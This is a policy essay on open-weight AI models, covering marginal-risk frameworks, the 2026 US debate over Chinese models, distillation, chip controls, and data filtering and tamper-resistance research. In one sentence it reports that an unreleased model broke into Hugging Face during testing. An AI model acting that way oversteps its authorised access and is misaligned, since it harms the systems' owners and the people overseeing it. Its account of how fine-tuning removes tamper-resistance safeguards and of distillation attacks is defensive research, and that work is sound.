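These conditions are strict. If an open model and a closed one are equally dangerous, for example, the danger doesn't count as marginal, however large it is. People could then use each model to excuse the other. NTIA noticed this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to distribute another. It wanted the government to manage the risks of both.

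The three conditions also help explain why NTIA found the evidence inconclusive in July 2024. Researchers had mostly studied models that were already public, and their results could serve as a baseline but couldn't show what a future model would add. A ban would have made the missing evidence harder to collect. NTIA was equally wary of simply promoting openness, because that would have limited the government's ability to understand and respond to new risks.

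Instead, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended that the government do three things:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would pay for research and, where it had the authority, require audits of the best closed models, since these show what open models will probably be able to do later. It would keep a list of possible disasters, including unlikely ones. Each would have warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and a set of possible responses.
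2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the lag between closed and open models. Restrictions work best during that time. They would also need better measures than size. Biden's order covered models with tens of billions of weights, but Meta's Llama 3, in a version with only 8 billion, beat the 70-billion version of Llama 2 on a number of tests.
3. **Act on it.** If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict the weights or require a licence before release. It could also act elsewhere, for example by controlling the materials for a weapon.

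An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training someone would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and where they could get the materials. If someone with a relevant master's degree could do it with supplies from an unregulated specialist shop, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the government could choose to do nothing.

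These questions are about what a person can do, regardless of which other models are available. The appendix therefore uses a fixed scale, while NTIA's third condition compares each new model with the latest open ones. NTIA didn't explain what officials should do if a model crossed a threshold on the scale but added almost nothing to its predecessors.

NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Trump revoked Biden's order less than six months later, but some of the work went ahead. NTIA had counted on the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI, found in 2026 tests that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind comparable closed models at hacking. That lag is an estimate of how much time there is to prepare before open models catch up. In June 2026, the Commerce Department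 also restricted access to two closed Claude models under export law, which NTIA had suggested as a possible basis for restrictions.

The thresholds seem to be the weak point. CAISI helped test Kimi K3 in July 2026, but officials in Washington still argued over whether to ban or limit such models, apparently without having agreed on what test result would trigger either step. NTIA had wanted officials to settle that in advance. A score measures how capable a model is, but officials still have to decide how much capability is too much, and arguing about it during a crisis is a bad way to decide.

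### How small increases add up

A rule based on marginal risk can approve every release and still let the total risk grow without limit. Suppose a release passes if it raises the risk by no more than 15% over the situation just before it, and each new model raises it by 10%. After n releases:

total risk = original risk × 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Increase over the previous state | Risk compared with the start | Verdict with a moving baseline | Verdict with a fixed baseline |
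|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 10% | 1.21 | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 10% | 1.46 | Pass | Fail |
| 8 | 10% | 2.14 | Pass | Fail |

With the moving baseline, all eight models pass and the risk more than doubles. With a baseline fixed at the start, the second model fails because the total increase would be 21%, and the risk stays at 1.10. Eight different companies could release the eight models, and each could correctly say it had added only a little risk.

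The moving baseline also gives developers a reason to split a large increase in risk across several releases. A model that raised the risk by 21% at once would fail. If its developer first published a weaker version that raised the risk by 10%, the full model would add only another 10% and would pass.

The calculation assumes that defences stay the same. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk after eight releases would be about 1.42 times the original instead of 2.14 times. To keep the risk constant, defenders would have to cut it by about 9% after each release, which is more plausible in software than in biology.

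Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about small increases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which a release is acceptable, but they don't quantify how large a total increase would be too much.

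Supporters of a moving baseline reply that a fixed one blocks releases that add no risk. Suppose a foreign company ignores the rule and publishes a model that raises the risk to 1.21. An equally capable American model would then fail the fixed test, even though attackers could already download the foreign one. Blocking the American model would deprive start-ups of a supplier without making anyone safer.

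This reply holds for true duplicates, but two models with the same test scores may differ in other ways. The newer one might run on cheaper chips, work better in an attacker's language, or be much easier to fine-tune. An analyst has to check all of this before concluding that the second model adds no risk.

A rule could combine the two baselines by approving any model that adds practically no risk to what is already public, and approving other models only if the total risk stays within 15% of a fixed starting point. In the example, the American duplicate would pass, but a model that took the risk to 1.33 would fail. This would stop companies that obey the rule from raising the risk step by step. It couldn't stop companies it doesn't cover, and each time one of them published a more dangerous model, the rule would allow everyone else to match it.

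### When a rival releases first

OpenAI wrote a version of this problem into its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has two danger levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches either. A section headed "Marginal risk" considers what happens if another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, but only if it does all of the following:

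- rigorously confirms that the other release has happened
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- tells the public that it is making the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unsafe release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This is partly true, because if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same question on ChatGPT prevents less harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

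The conditions make the clause less permissive than it first appears, but the last one is weak when the rival's model is open, because almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective than the safeguards left on a private copy of an open one. Restraint therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, which the company would be making while losing customers to the rival.

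The clause would help OpenAI much less if it wanted to publish weights of its own. Neither its open model nor a rival's would have monitoring, so OpenAI would need another protection that survives a download, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It would then have to show that this was more protective than whatever the rival had done.

OpenAI's danger levels, however, use a fixed baseline. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It would still count as High even if a dozen free models could do the same. OpenAI uses a moving baseline only to decide how carefully to guard a model. This is better than moving both baselines, because the company can't relax its safeguards by declaring that the danger has gone.

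Later documents kept most of this in place. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and Europe and keeps the 2021 baseline for biology. OpenAI (2026) also announced then that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

That August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the older framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to two concerns, that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking and that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was still using the older framework when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, so the clause about rivals presumably still applied. OpenAI could use the rewrite to explain how the clause works when the rival's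 model is open.

The framework that Z.ai helped write has a different kind of moving baseline, the best closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that are better than the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and simplified tests for those well below them. An open model could therefore move into a lighter testing category just because OpenAI or Anthropic had released a better model.

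This makes sense as a way to direct scarce testing effort, but the closed frontier is a poor measure of what attackers already have. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, for example, so a criminal couldn't use it as a substitute for GLM-5.3. An open model can be months behind the closed frontier and still be the most dangerous one a criminal can get. Tse and colleagues correct for this elsewhere by proposing lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and by asking developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by retraining them.

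### The missing measure of marginal benefit

The competition case has no method comparable to the six steps. Kapoor and colleagues list reduced market concentration among the benefits of open models but acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks. They also leave out what society loses when a developer doesn't release a model. NTIA wanted officials to consider indicators of benefit, but its sample grid for weapons includes none.

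A matching measure would be:

marginal benefit = competition with the release − competition without it

The benefit of a new open model also depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, the start-up that checks contracts would pay its closed supplier up to $40,000 a month if there were no usable open model, and up to $27,000 if there were one. Suppose a better open model appears with the same hosting and switching costs, and using it would reduce the start-up's monthly revenue by only $1,000 instead of $4,000. The most the start-up would pay its closed supplier then falls to $24,000. The new model is worth up to $16,000 a month to the start-up compared with having no open model, but only up to $3,000 compared with having the existing one.

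Supporters of open weights often compare having open models with having none, which is like comparing an attacker's new model with web search instead of with existing models. Nagle and Yue's estimate of how much more users would have paid without open models covers all of those models together, and the value of a single release could be a tiny fraction of that. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 models at around $6 million, but a start-up saves that sum by downloading them only if it would otherwise have trained similar models itself. If a similar model was already free, the start-up saves almost nothing.

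An economist who wanted to measure the marginal benefit of a release could count several things:

| What to count | How to measure it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | What customers pay for work of the same quality | Prices for similar work that the new model can't do |
| More choice of supplier | Independent developers and hosts that customers could realistically use | The number before the release |
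| New businesses | Start-ups that launch or survive because of the model | Start-ups that use other models |
| Duration | Months until another open model does the job as well | No release at all |

A fifth Chinese supplier should count for less than a first European one, because one government decision could cut off all the Chinese suppliers. How long a release's benefit lasts also matters, because strong open models now appear nearly every month. A release that saves customers $10 million a month is worth $120 million if no equally good open model arrives for a year, but $20 million if one arrives after two months.

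Some of the money that customers save is revenue that OpenAI or Anthropic loses, so not all of it is a gain to society. The clearest gain comes from work that people couldn't afford to do before, such as a small law firm checking contracts it used to skip. A competition authority may still care about the whole saving, because its job is to stop powerful sellers from overcharging.

Small benefits accumulate just as small risks do. Eight releases that each lower prices by 5% would together lower them by about 34%. A fair comparison of risks and benefits therefore uses the same starting point for both. Comparing the risk of the latest model with the benefits of every open model since 2023 will nearly always favour release, while comparing the risks of all those models with the benefits of the latest one will nearly always favour restriction.

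With an estimate of the benefit, a developer or regulator could work out how much extra risk would be too much:

highest acceptable rise in the chance of an attack = marginal benefit ÷ cost of the attack

If a release is worth $100 million and an attack would cost $100 billion, the release is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that attack by less than 0.1 percentage points. No current test can detect a change that small. Even Active Site's laboratory trial couldn't establish whether AI made novices more or less likely to succeed.

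## The proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models

The US government can't control what Chinese companies publish, so in July 2026 some American officials considered banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open weights. Anthropic refused to sign it but also opposed the ban.

### From Kimi K3 to Amodei's reply

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although government testers found it well behind them at hacking. In *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, Shepard (2026) reports that the launch rattled investors and prompted talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

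The officials' main complaint was distillation, which takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. In July, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had tried to copy Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's embassy had denied similar accusations in the spring, TechRadar reported.

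Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, though the US had no detailed safety standards for its own models. News reports then suggested that the government might ban US companies from using Chinese open models or impose sanctions on the laboratories it accused.

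Nvidia and Microsoft led the open letter, which came out on 24 July. Its signatories eventually included dozens of start-ups and Y Combinator, which invests in them. The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. It did not mention China or Moonshot. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 235 companies by 2 August. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

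Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing.

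### What the government has done since

The measures the administration announced between July and the end of November restrict the government's use of Chinese models and China's access to American chips. None of them stops a private company from downloading Kimi K3.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July, the same day as the open letter, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, so a start-up that wants to sell to these agencies has to use a different model. Agencies can ask for exceptions. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders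 removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

DHS was worried that government users' prompts would end up on servers in China and that the models might contain malware. The worry about prompts applies to DeepSeek's own app and API, but not to a copy of the weights on an American server.

Congress was considering broader versions of the same policy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that a House bill of 1 October would bar the whole federal government from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern". A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies. Neither had become law by mid-October.

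The administration has been slower to punish the companies themselves. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), and in mid-October it still hadn't acted against the open-weight developers. On 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment entities, but Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the case concerned trade secrets stolen by a Google employee, not distillation. China's commerce ministry objected to both the sanctions and the DeepSeek order and promised "all necessary measures" to defend Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S.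 sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The most important step was probably a Commerce Department rule of 16 November. Chinese developers had been getting around chip controls by renting American chips in other people's data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts chip sales to such data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

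### Testing the letter's claims

The letter argues that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application makers, which lowers costs. The evidence for this is good for hosting, mixed for the prices of closed models and poor for chips. Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The summer's price cuts fit that qualification because they did not extend to OpenAI's flagship model.

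But the letter defends open weights in general, while the proposed ban covered only Chinese ones. A supporter of the ban could agree with every word about competition and tell American companies to use Muse Spark Open, or Beam, which the American start-up Reflection AI released in October. That advice has a cost, because the strongest open models are usually Chinese. In the earlier example, a good open model that lost the start-up $4,000 a month in revenue kept its closed supplier's bill to $27,000. Suppose that model is Chinese, and the best American substitute would lose the start-up $10,000. A ban would let the supplier charge up to $33,000:

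$18,000 hosting + $5,000 switching + $10,000 lost revenue = $33,000

The extra $6,000 would go to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

The letter also says that open weights give customers control over their data and protect them from being locked into one provider, and Amodei agrees. But open weights don't protect customers from a government ban. Alibaba can't take back the copy of Qwen that Thomson Reuters adapted for document review, but a US ban could make it illegal to use. Harvey would have to rebuild its Tenet model on something other than Kimi K3. A ban would also have to specify how much a model can draw on a Chinese one and still be legal. The Senate's proposal would count a model as derived from a Chinese one if it was made by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or distillation, and outsiders may be unable to tell which models those are.

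The letter's weakest claim is about safety. It compares models to open-source software, which can be more secure than secret code because many people look for flaws. Outsiders have learned a lot from published weights, and Irregular and Epoch AI could test GLM-5.3 in ways that Z.ai might never have chosen. But nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of weights, as a programmer can by reading source code. Repairs also differ, because Linux users install a fix to stay safe, while a criminal has every reason to keep the dangerous version of a model.

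The letter is right that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see. Outside testers therefore need access to these models, but developers can provide it without publishing the weights.

Amodei rejects the idea that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. He wants tests before release to settle the question, but such tests reveal little about how criminals and defenders will behave. The letter is sometimes more careful than he suggests, saying only that safety "may depend" on more people testing models. Its request for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is less careful, because protections introduced only after harm is proven come too late for a model that anyone can already download.

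### Five ways to restrict a model

The government could restrict the use of Chinese models, the publication or export of weights, the chips developers train on, or the copying of American models. These measures differ mostly in who has to obey them.

| Measure | Who has to obey | Effect on competition | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | US companies and hosts | Removes many of the best substitutes for closed models | Very little, because criminals can ignore it |
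| Ban on publishing | Developers in the US | Removes new American open models and leaves the Chinese ones | Prevents misuse of new American open models only |
| Export controls on weights | American developers | Send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers | Little, if a foreign developer publishes an equal model |
| Chip controls | Chipmakers and data centres | Fewer and later Chinese models | Delay more dangerous Chinese models |
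| Action against distillation | Customers of American APIs and clouds | Depends on whether honest start-ups lose access too | Delays models that rely on copying |

A ban on business use would be easiest to enforce against large companies. Amazon would stop hosting Kimi K3, and a bank's lawyers would make the bank stop using it, but a criminal could still get the file from a foreign site. The case for a narrow ban is stronger, because a model could contain hidden malicious behaviour and a power company or ministry may not want to take that chance. This supports restrictions on sensitive systems like those DHS imposed, but it doesn't justify stopping a small law firm from using Qwen to summarise contracts.

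Export controls are an odd remedy for Chinese models because they restrict exports from America, while the proposed ban concerned imports. They could stop American developers from publishing open weights, since anyone abroad can download them. The Biden administration avoided this in January 2025 by restricting the weights of powerful closed models but not open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. An article in Just Security predicted that controls on open models would be porous and could reduce American influence.

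The order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave some idea of the side effects a ban could have. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers in any country could download it, while Fable and Mythos were offline for nearly three weeks. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raised the question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends its model a question and gets an answer.

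Chip controls are easier to enforce because few companies make advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide, though smugglers still get some through. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a release every six months, Moonshot's newest model is three months old on average. With a release every year, it is six months old:

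average age of the newest model = time between releases ÷ 2

Chip controls would give defenders time to repair their software, but start-ups would wait just as long for a better model, so the controls don't avoid the conflict between the two camps. Their other purpose is to stop China's government from building the strongest AI, which is Amodei's main concern.

The controls also don't affect weights that are already public. Another Just Security article argues that the controls may buy time but can't determine which country leads in AI, because open releases spread new methods around the world.

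American developers can act against distillation themselves. In October, Anthropic described new defences that detect bulk copying, limit suspicious accounts and hide more of Claude's reasoning. It said they had cut the amount of reasoning text that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of cases. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. One company's defences may simply move the copying elsewhere. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai as copiers. The agencies said the companies spread their requests over many platforms, including resellers that hide their customers' identities.

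The three agencies advised developers to share information about such customers. That is sensible, but competition officials would want to know if the largest AI companies began agreeing on whom to refuse, and would want the offence carefully defined. In their warning, the agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, and Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer from its own larger model. A rule against fake accounts and evasion would still allow such work, but treating all distillation as theft could hurt start-ups and open-model developers that copied nobody. The letter and Amodei both call for targeted legal and commercial measures, so their positions on distillation are closer than the public argument suggested.

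In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The pressure looked more serious by November, when The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a clampdown by the government and American AI companies on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

### The free-speech objection

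A ban on publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it is published. In the 1990s the government used export law to restrict encryption software, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his program. A panel of appeals judges agreed with him in 1999. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

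The government could reply that nobody exchanges ideas by reading weights. It could also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule that covered only models with proven hacking ability would therefore have a better chance in court than a ban on all open weights.

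A ban on using Chinese models might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in America. But the Court relied on the risk that China would collect data on 170 million American users, and a model running on a bank's own computers sends no data to China. Chip controls and limits on API accounts restrict trade more than publication, so the First Amendment is much less of an obstacle to them.

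### Who would profit

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting safety rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration on AI, have accused the closed developers of this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that after Anthropic refused to sign the letter, Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business.

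Anthropic would certainly have profited from the ban, since its customers would have lost their cheapest alternatives. Amodei's public opposition is evidence against the charge, but not very strong evidence, because he wrote after hundreds of companies had come out against restrictions, when he had little to lose by opposing the ban. The measures he prefers would also help Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and testing would add to every serious competitor's costs.

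The details of his testing proposal count in his favour. He would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and apply the same tests to closed models. Anthropic also supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that don't comply. Anthropic would have to obey both sets of rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version of the bill. But a company worth nearly $1 trillion can pay for a test much more easily than a new rival, so the charge could still be right if the exemption is too narrow or the tests are too expensive.

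Any objection to Anthropic's argument based on its profit motive would also apply to the letter's signatories, who had commercial interests of their own. They included companies that sell chips (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), rent out machines (Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave) or host open models (Together AI and Fireworks AI). Notion and Zendesk sell software that costs less to run when AI gets cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that buy AI. Nvidia had also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI. Some signatories would benefit from the computing power and shared datasets that the letter asks the government to support.

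Signing committed Google and OpenAI to nothing, and their absence had been attracting attention before they signed. OpenAI had also been warning policymakers about powerful open models. The two companies' support is therefore less convincing than it would normally be from companies that seem to have signed against their interest.

An interest in the outcome may explain why people make an argument, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. For example, criminals would ignore a ban on business use whether or not Amodei said so. Interests matter most when outsiders can't check a claim, as with Anthropic's figure of 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which comes from its own records. The security agencies later made similar allegations, which lends the claim some support, but they may have relied partly on information from the same American companies.

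### Beijing could close the models itself

The Chinese government is the only authority that can readily stop Chinese developers from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it hasn't decided how much open release to allow. In his July speech, President Xi encouraged open source but also asked for "security and controllability", which some observers overlooked. Webster points out that Chinese policy has long treated development and security as equally important, and that Xi's phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan, which predates modern language models.

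China gains a good deal from the releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American models. A developer short of chips may struggle to serve customers while it trains its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of them. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged these releases, which worry American officials.

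Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop allowing open-weight releases. China already monitors the platforms that people would need to organise a revolt, and the best models require very expensive hardware. He thinks fear of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason. Beijing evidently did not consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish, but it might decide differently about a model that could break into Chinese banks.

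Amodei hopes that China might also cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten it as much as anyone. If China limited dangerous releases, it would prevent far more misuse than an American ban on business use would, because criminals everywhere would be unable to get the new weights. American start-ups would keep the models they had already downloaded but would need another source for new ones.

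## Ways to keep the benefits while releasing less

A developer can release weights that lack the most dangerous knowledge, or keep the full model on its own servers and let people use and adapt it there. Governments can make suppliers of closed models treat customers and rivals more fairly. Removing knowledge looks promising for preventing misuse in biology, but much less so for hacking. Hosted access and antitrust remedies can lower a start-up's costs, but they leave it dependent on a supplier.

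### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model trained without any text on making viruses more dangerous should contain little information about it. Training a model to refuse requests does not remove such information. If the information was never there, an attacker has to add it through further training, which takes suitable material as well as computing power.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms common in papers on risky biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a small AI model to keep harmless documents from being removed in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

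The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics closely related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, but about equally well on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training.

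The researchers also trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia text. The filtered ones still lacked the dangerous knowledge afterwards, while a safeguard added after the original training quickly stopped working. A start-up that fine-tunes a filtered model on legal contracts is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

Removing whole documents also loses harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, so a biology article could keep everything except its medical passages. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with whole documents removed. The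 token-filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

These results come from small models. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and neither team tested whether its models could help someone carry out a dangerous project. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that one attempt at filtering gpt-oss, a much more capable model, was ineffective. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering can disappear.

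A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues think a model adds little in such cases if its user could have found the same passage with a search engine. But a model might still help a novice understand the passage, and nobody had tested how much worse a filtered model is at finding and using information in long, realistic tasks.

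The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps of training isn't much. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting good material and note that the research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make. A well-funded group could afford that, so filtering is probably better protection against amateurs than against governments.

### Making a finished model harder to change

A developer that has already trained its model can't filter the data without paying to train it again. Tamper-resistant training changes the finished model instead, making later training less likely to restore a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text and is meant to leave its other processing intact. Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering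 did. It also stopped models from using dangerous information supplied with a question, which filtering couldn't do. The two methods worked better together than separately, but the combination still failed the hardest test.

Inventors of these defences often report that they survive thousands of steps of further training. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that outside testers had broken even the best defences within several hundred steps, and that the defences that lasted longer tended to make models less knowledgeable and less fluent. According to a 2026 preprint described in *Media Monitor*, no current approach withstands all tampering. *TamperBench* (2026), which covered 21 open-weight models, also found current defences largely unsuccessful.

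A defence that blocked all retraining would be bad for competition. The university researchers who turned LLaMA into new chatbots for a few hundred dollars needed to change its weights, and so does a start-up that adapts an open model to its own product. A useful defence has to block training on dangerous material but allow training on ordinary material such as contracts or customer emails, which is harder than blocking all retraining.

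### Putting the knowledge in a removable module

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for one training run to produce both a restricted model and a full one. The researchers, from Anthropic and the software company AE Studio, add a small module for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the main part of the model. A virology paper always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the main part, so much of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module before publishing the weights.

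In the most realistic experiment, a model with 800 million weights was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With its modules deleted, the model performed about as well in general, and about as poorly on the four subjects, as one trained on filtered data. The same was true of models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

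The main advantage is cost. A developer that wanted one general version of its model and four others, each with a different special subject, would need five training runs if it relied on filtering. The modular method needs one. The developer can also combine the modules as it likes:

number of possible versions = 2^(number of modules)

Four modules give 16 versions. A vaccine company could have virology without nuclear physics, for example.

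The method also works better than filtering when labels are missing, as they will be in any dataset of trillions of tokens. Roland and colleagues expressed each model's knowledge of a subject as the share of ordinary training that would produce the same result, so a lower score means more of the knowledge is gone. When they labelled only half the data, deleting modules reduced the score to 0.60, while filtering reduced it only to 0.85. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, but part of it reflects general language ability, which helps with any subject.

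Nobody has shown that the method works on frontier models, or that the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but did not test what they could do, and they tested them against only limited retraining. They expect a determined adversary to recover some of what was removed. Amodei called the research promising in Anthropic's July statement, but Anthropic helped produce it, and it is still a laboratory result.

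If it does work, the developer could publish the general version and keep the sensitive modules on its own servers for approved customers. The start-up that checks contracts would lose nothing, because it has no use for virology. A small vaccine company would still depend on the developer for the part it needs most.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests. They suspect it works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of the biology that raises misuse concerns fits this description. A model can be good at summarising contracts, writing software or even teaching school biology without knowing how to alter a dangerous virus.

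Hacking overlaps far more with ordinary work. Programmers have to recognise flaws in software to repair them, and attackers look for the same flaws. If a developer removed everything that helps a model find flaws, the model would also write worse code and be less useful to defenders. Few developers would accept that loss, since coding is the largest single use of models on OpenRouter by spending. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists separating offensive from defensive skills as an open question.

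In the AE Studio and Anthropic experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while most of the model's programming knowledge came from code in the main training data. Deleting the module removed specialist knowledge, but the researchers did not test whether the remaining model could hack.

Models also learn to hack through practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it look for software flaws in controlled environments, and another developer could leave that training out. This should help, but a model that gets better at programming and at working alone for hours will probably get better at hacking too.

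The technical methods are therefore most promising for biology, where the evidence of danger is so far weaker than for cyberattacks but the worst case is deadlier. They offer no good way to release a top programming model without also releasing much of its ability to attack computers.

### Access without a public download

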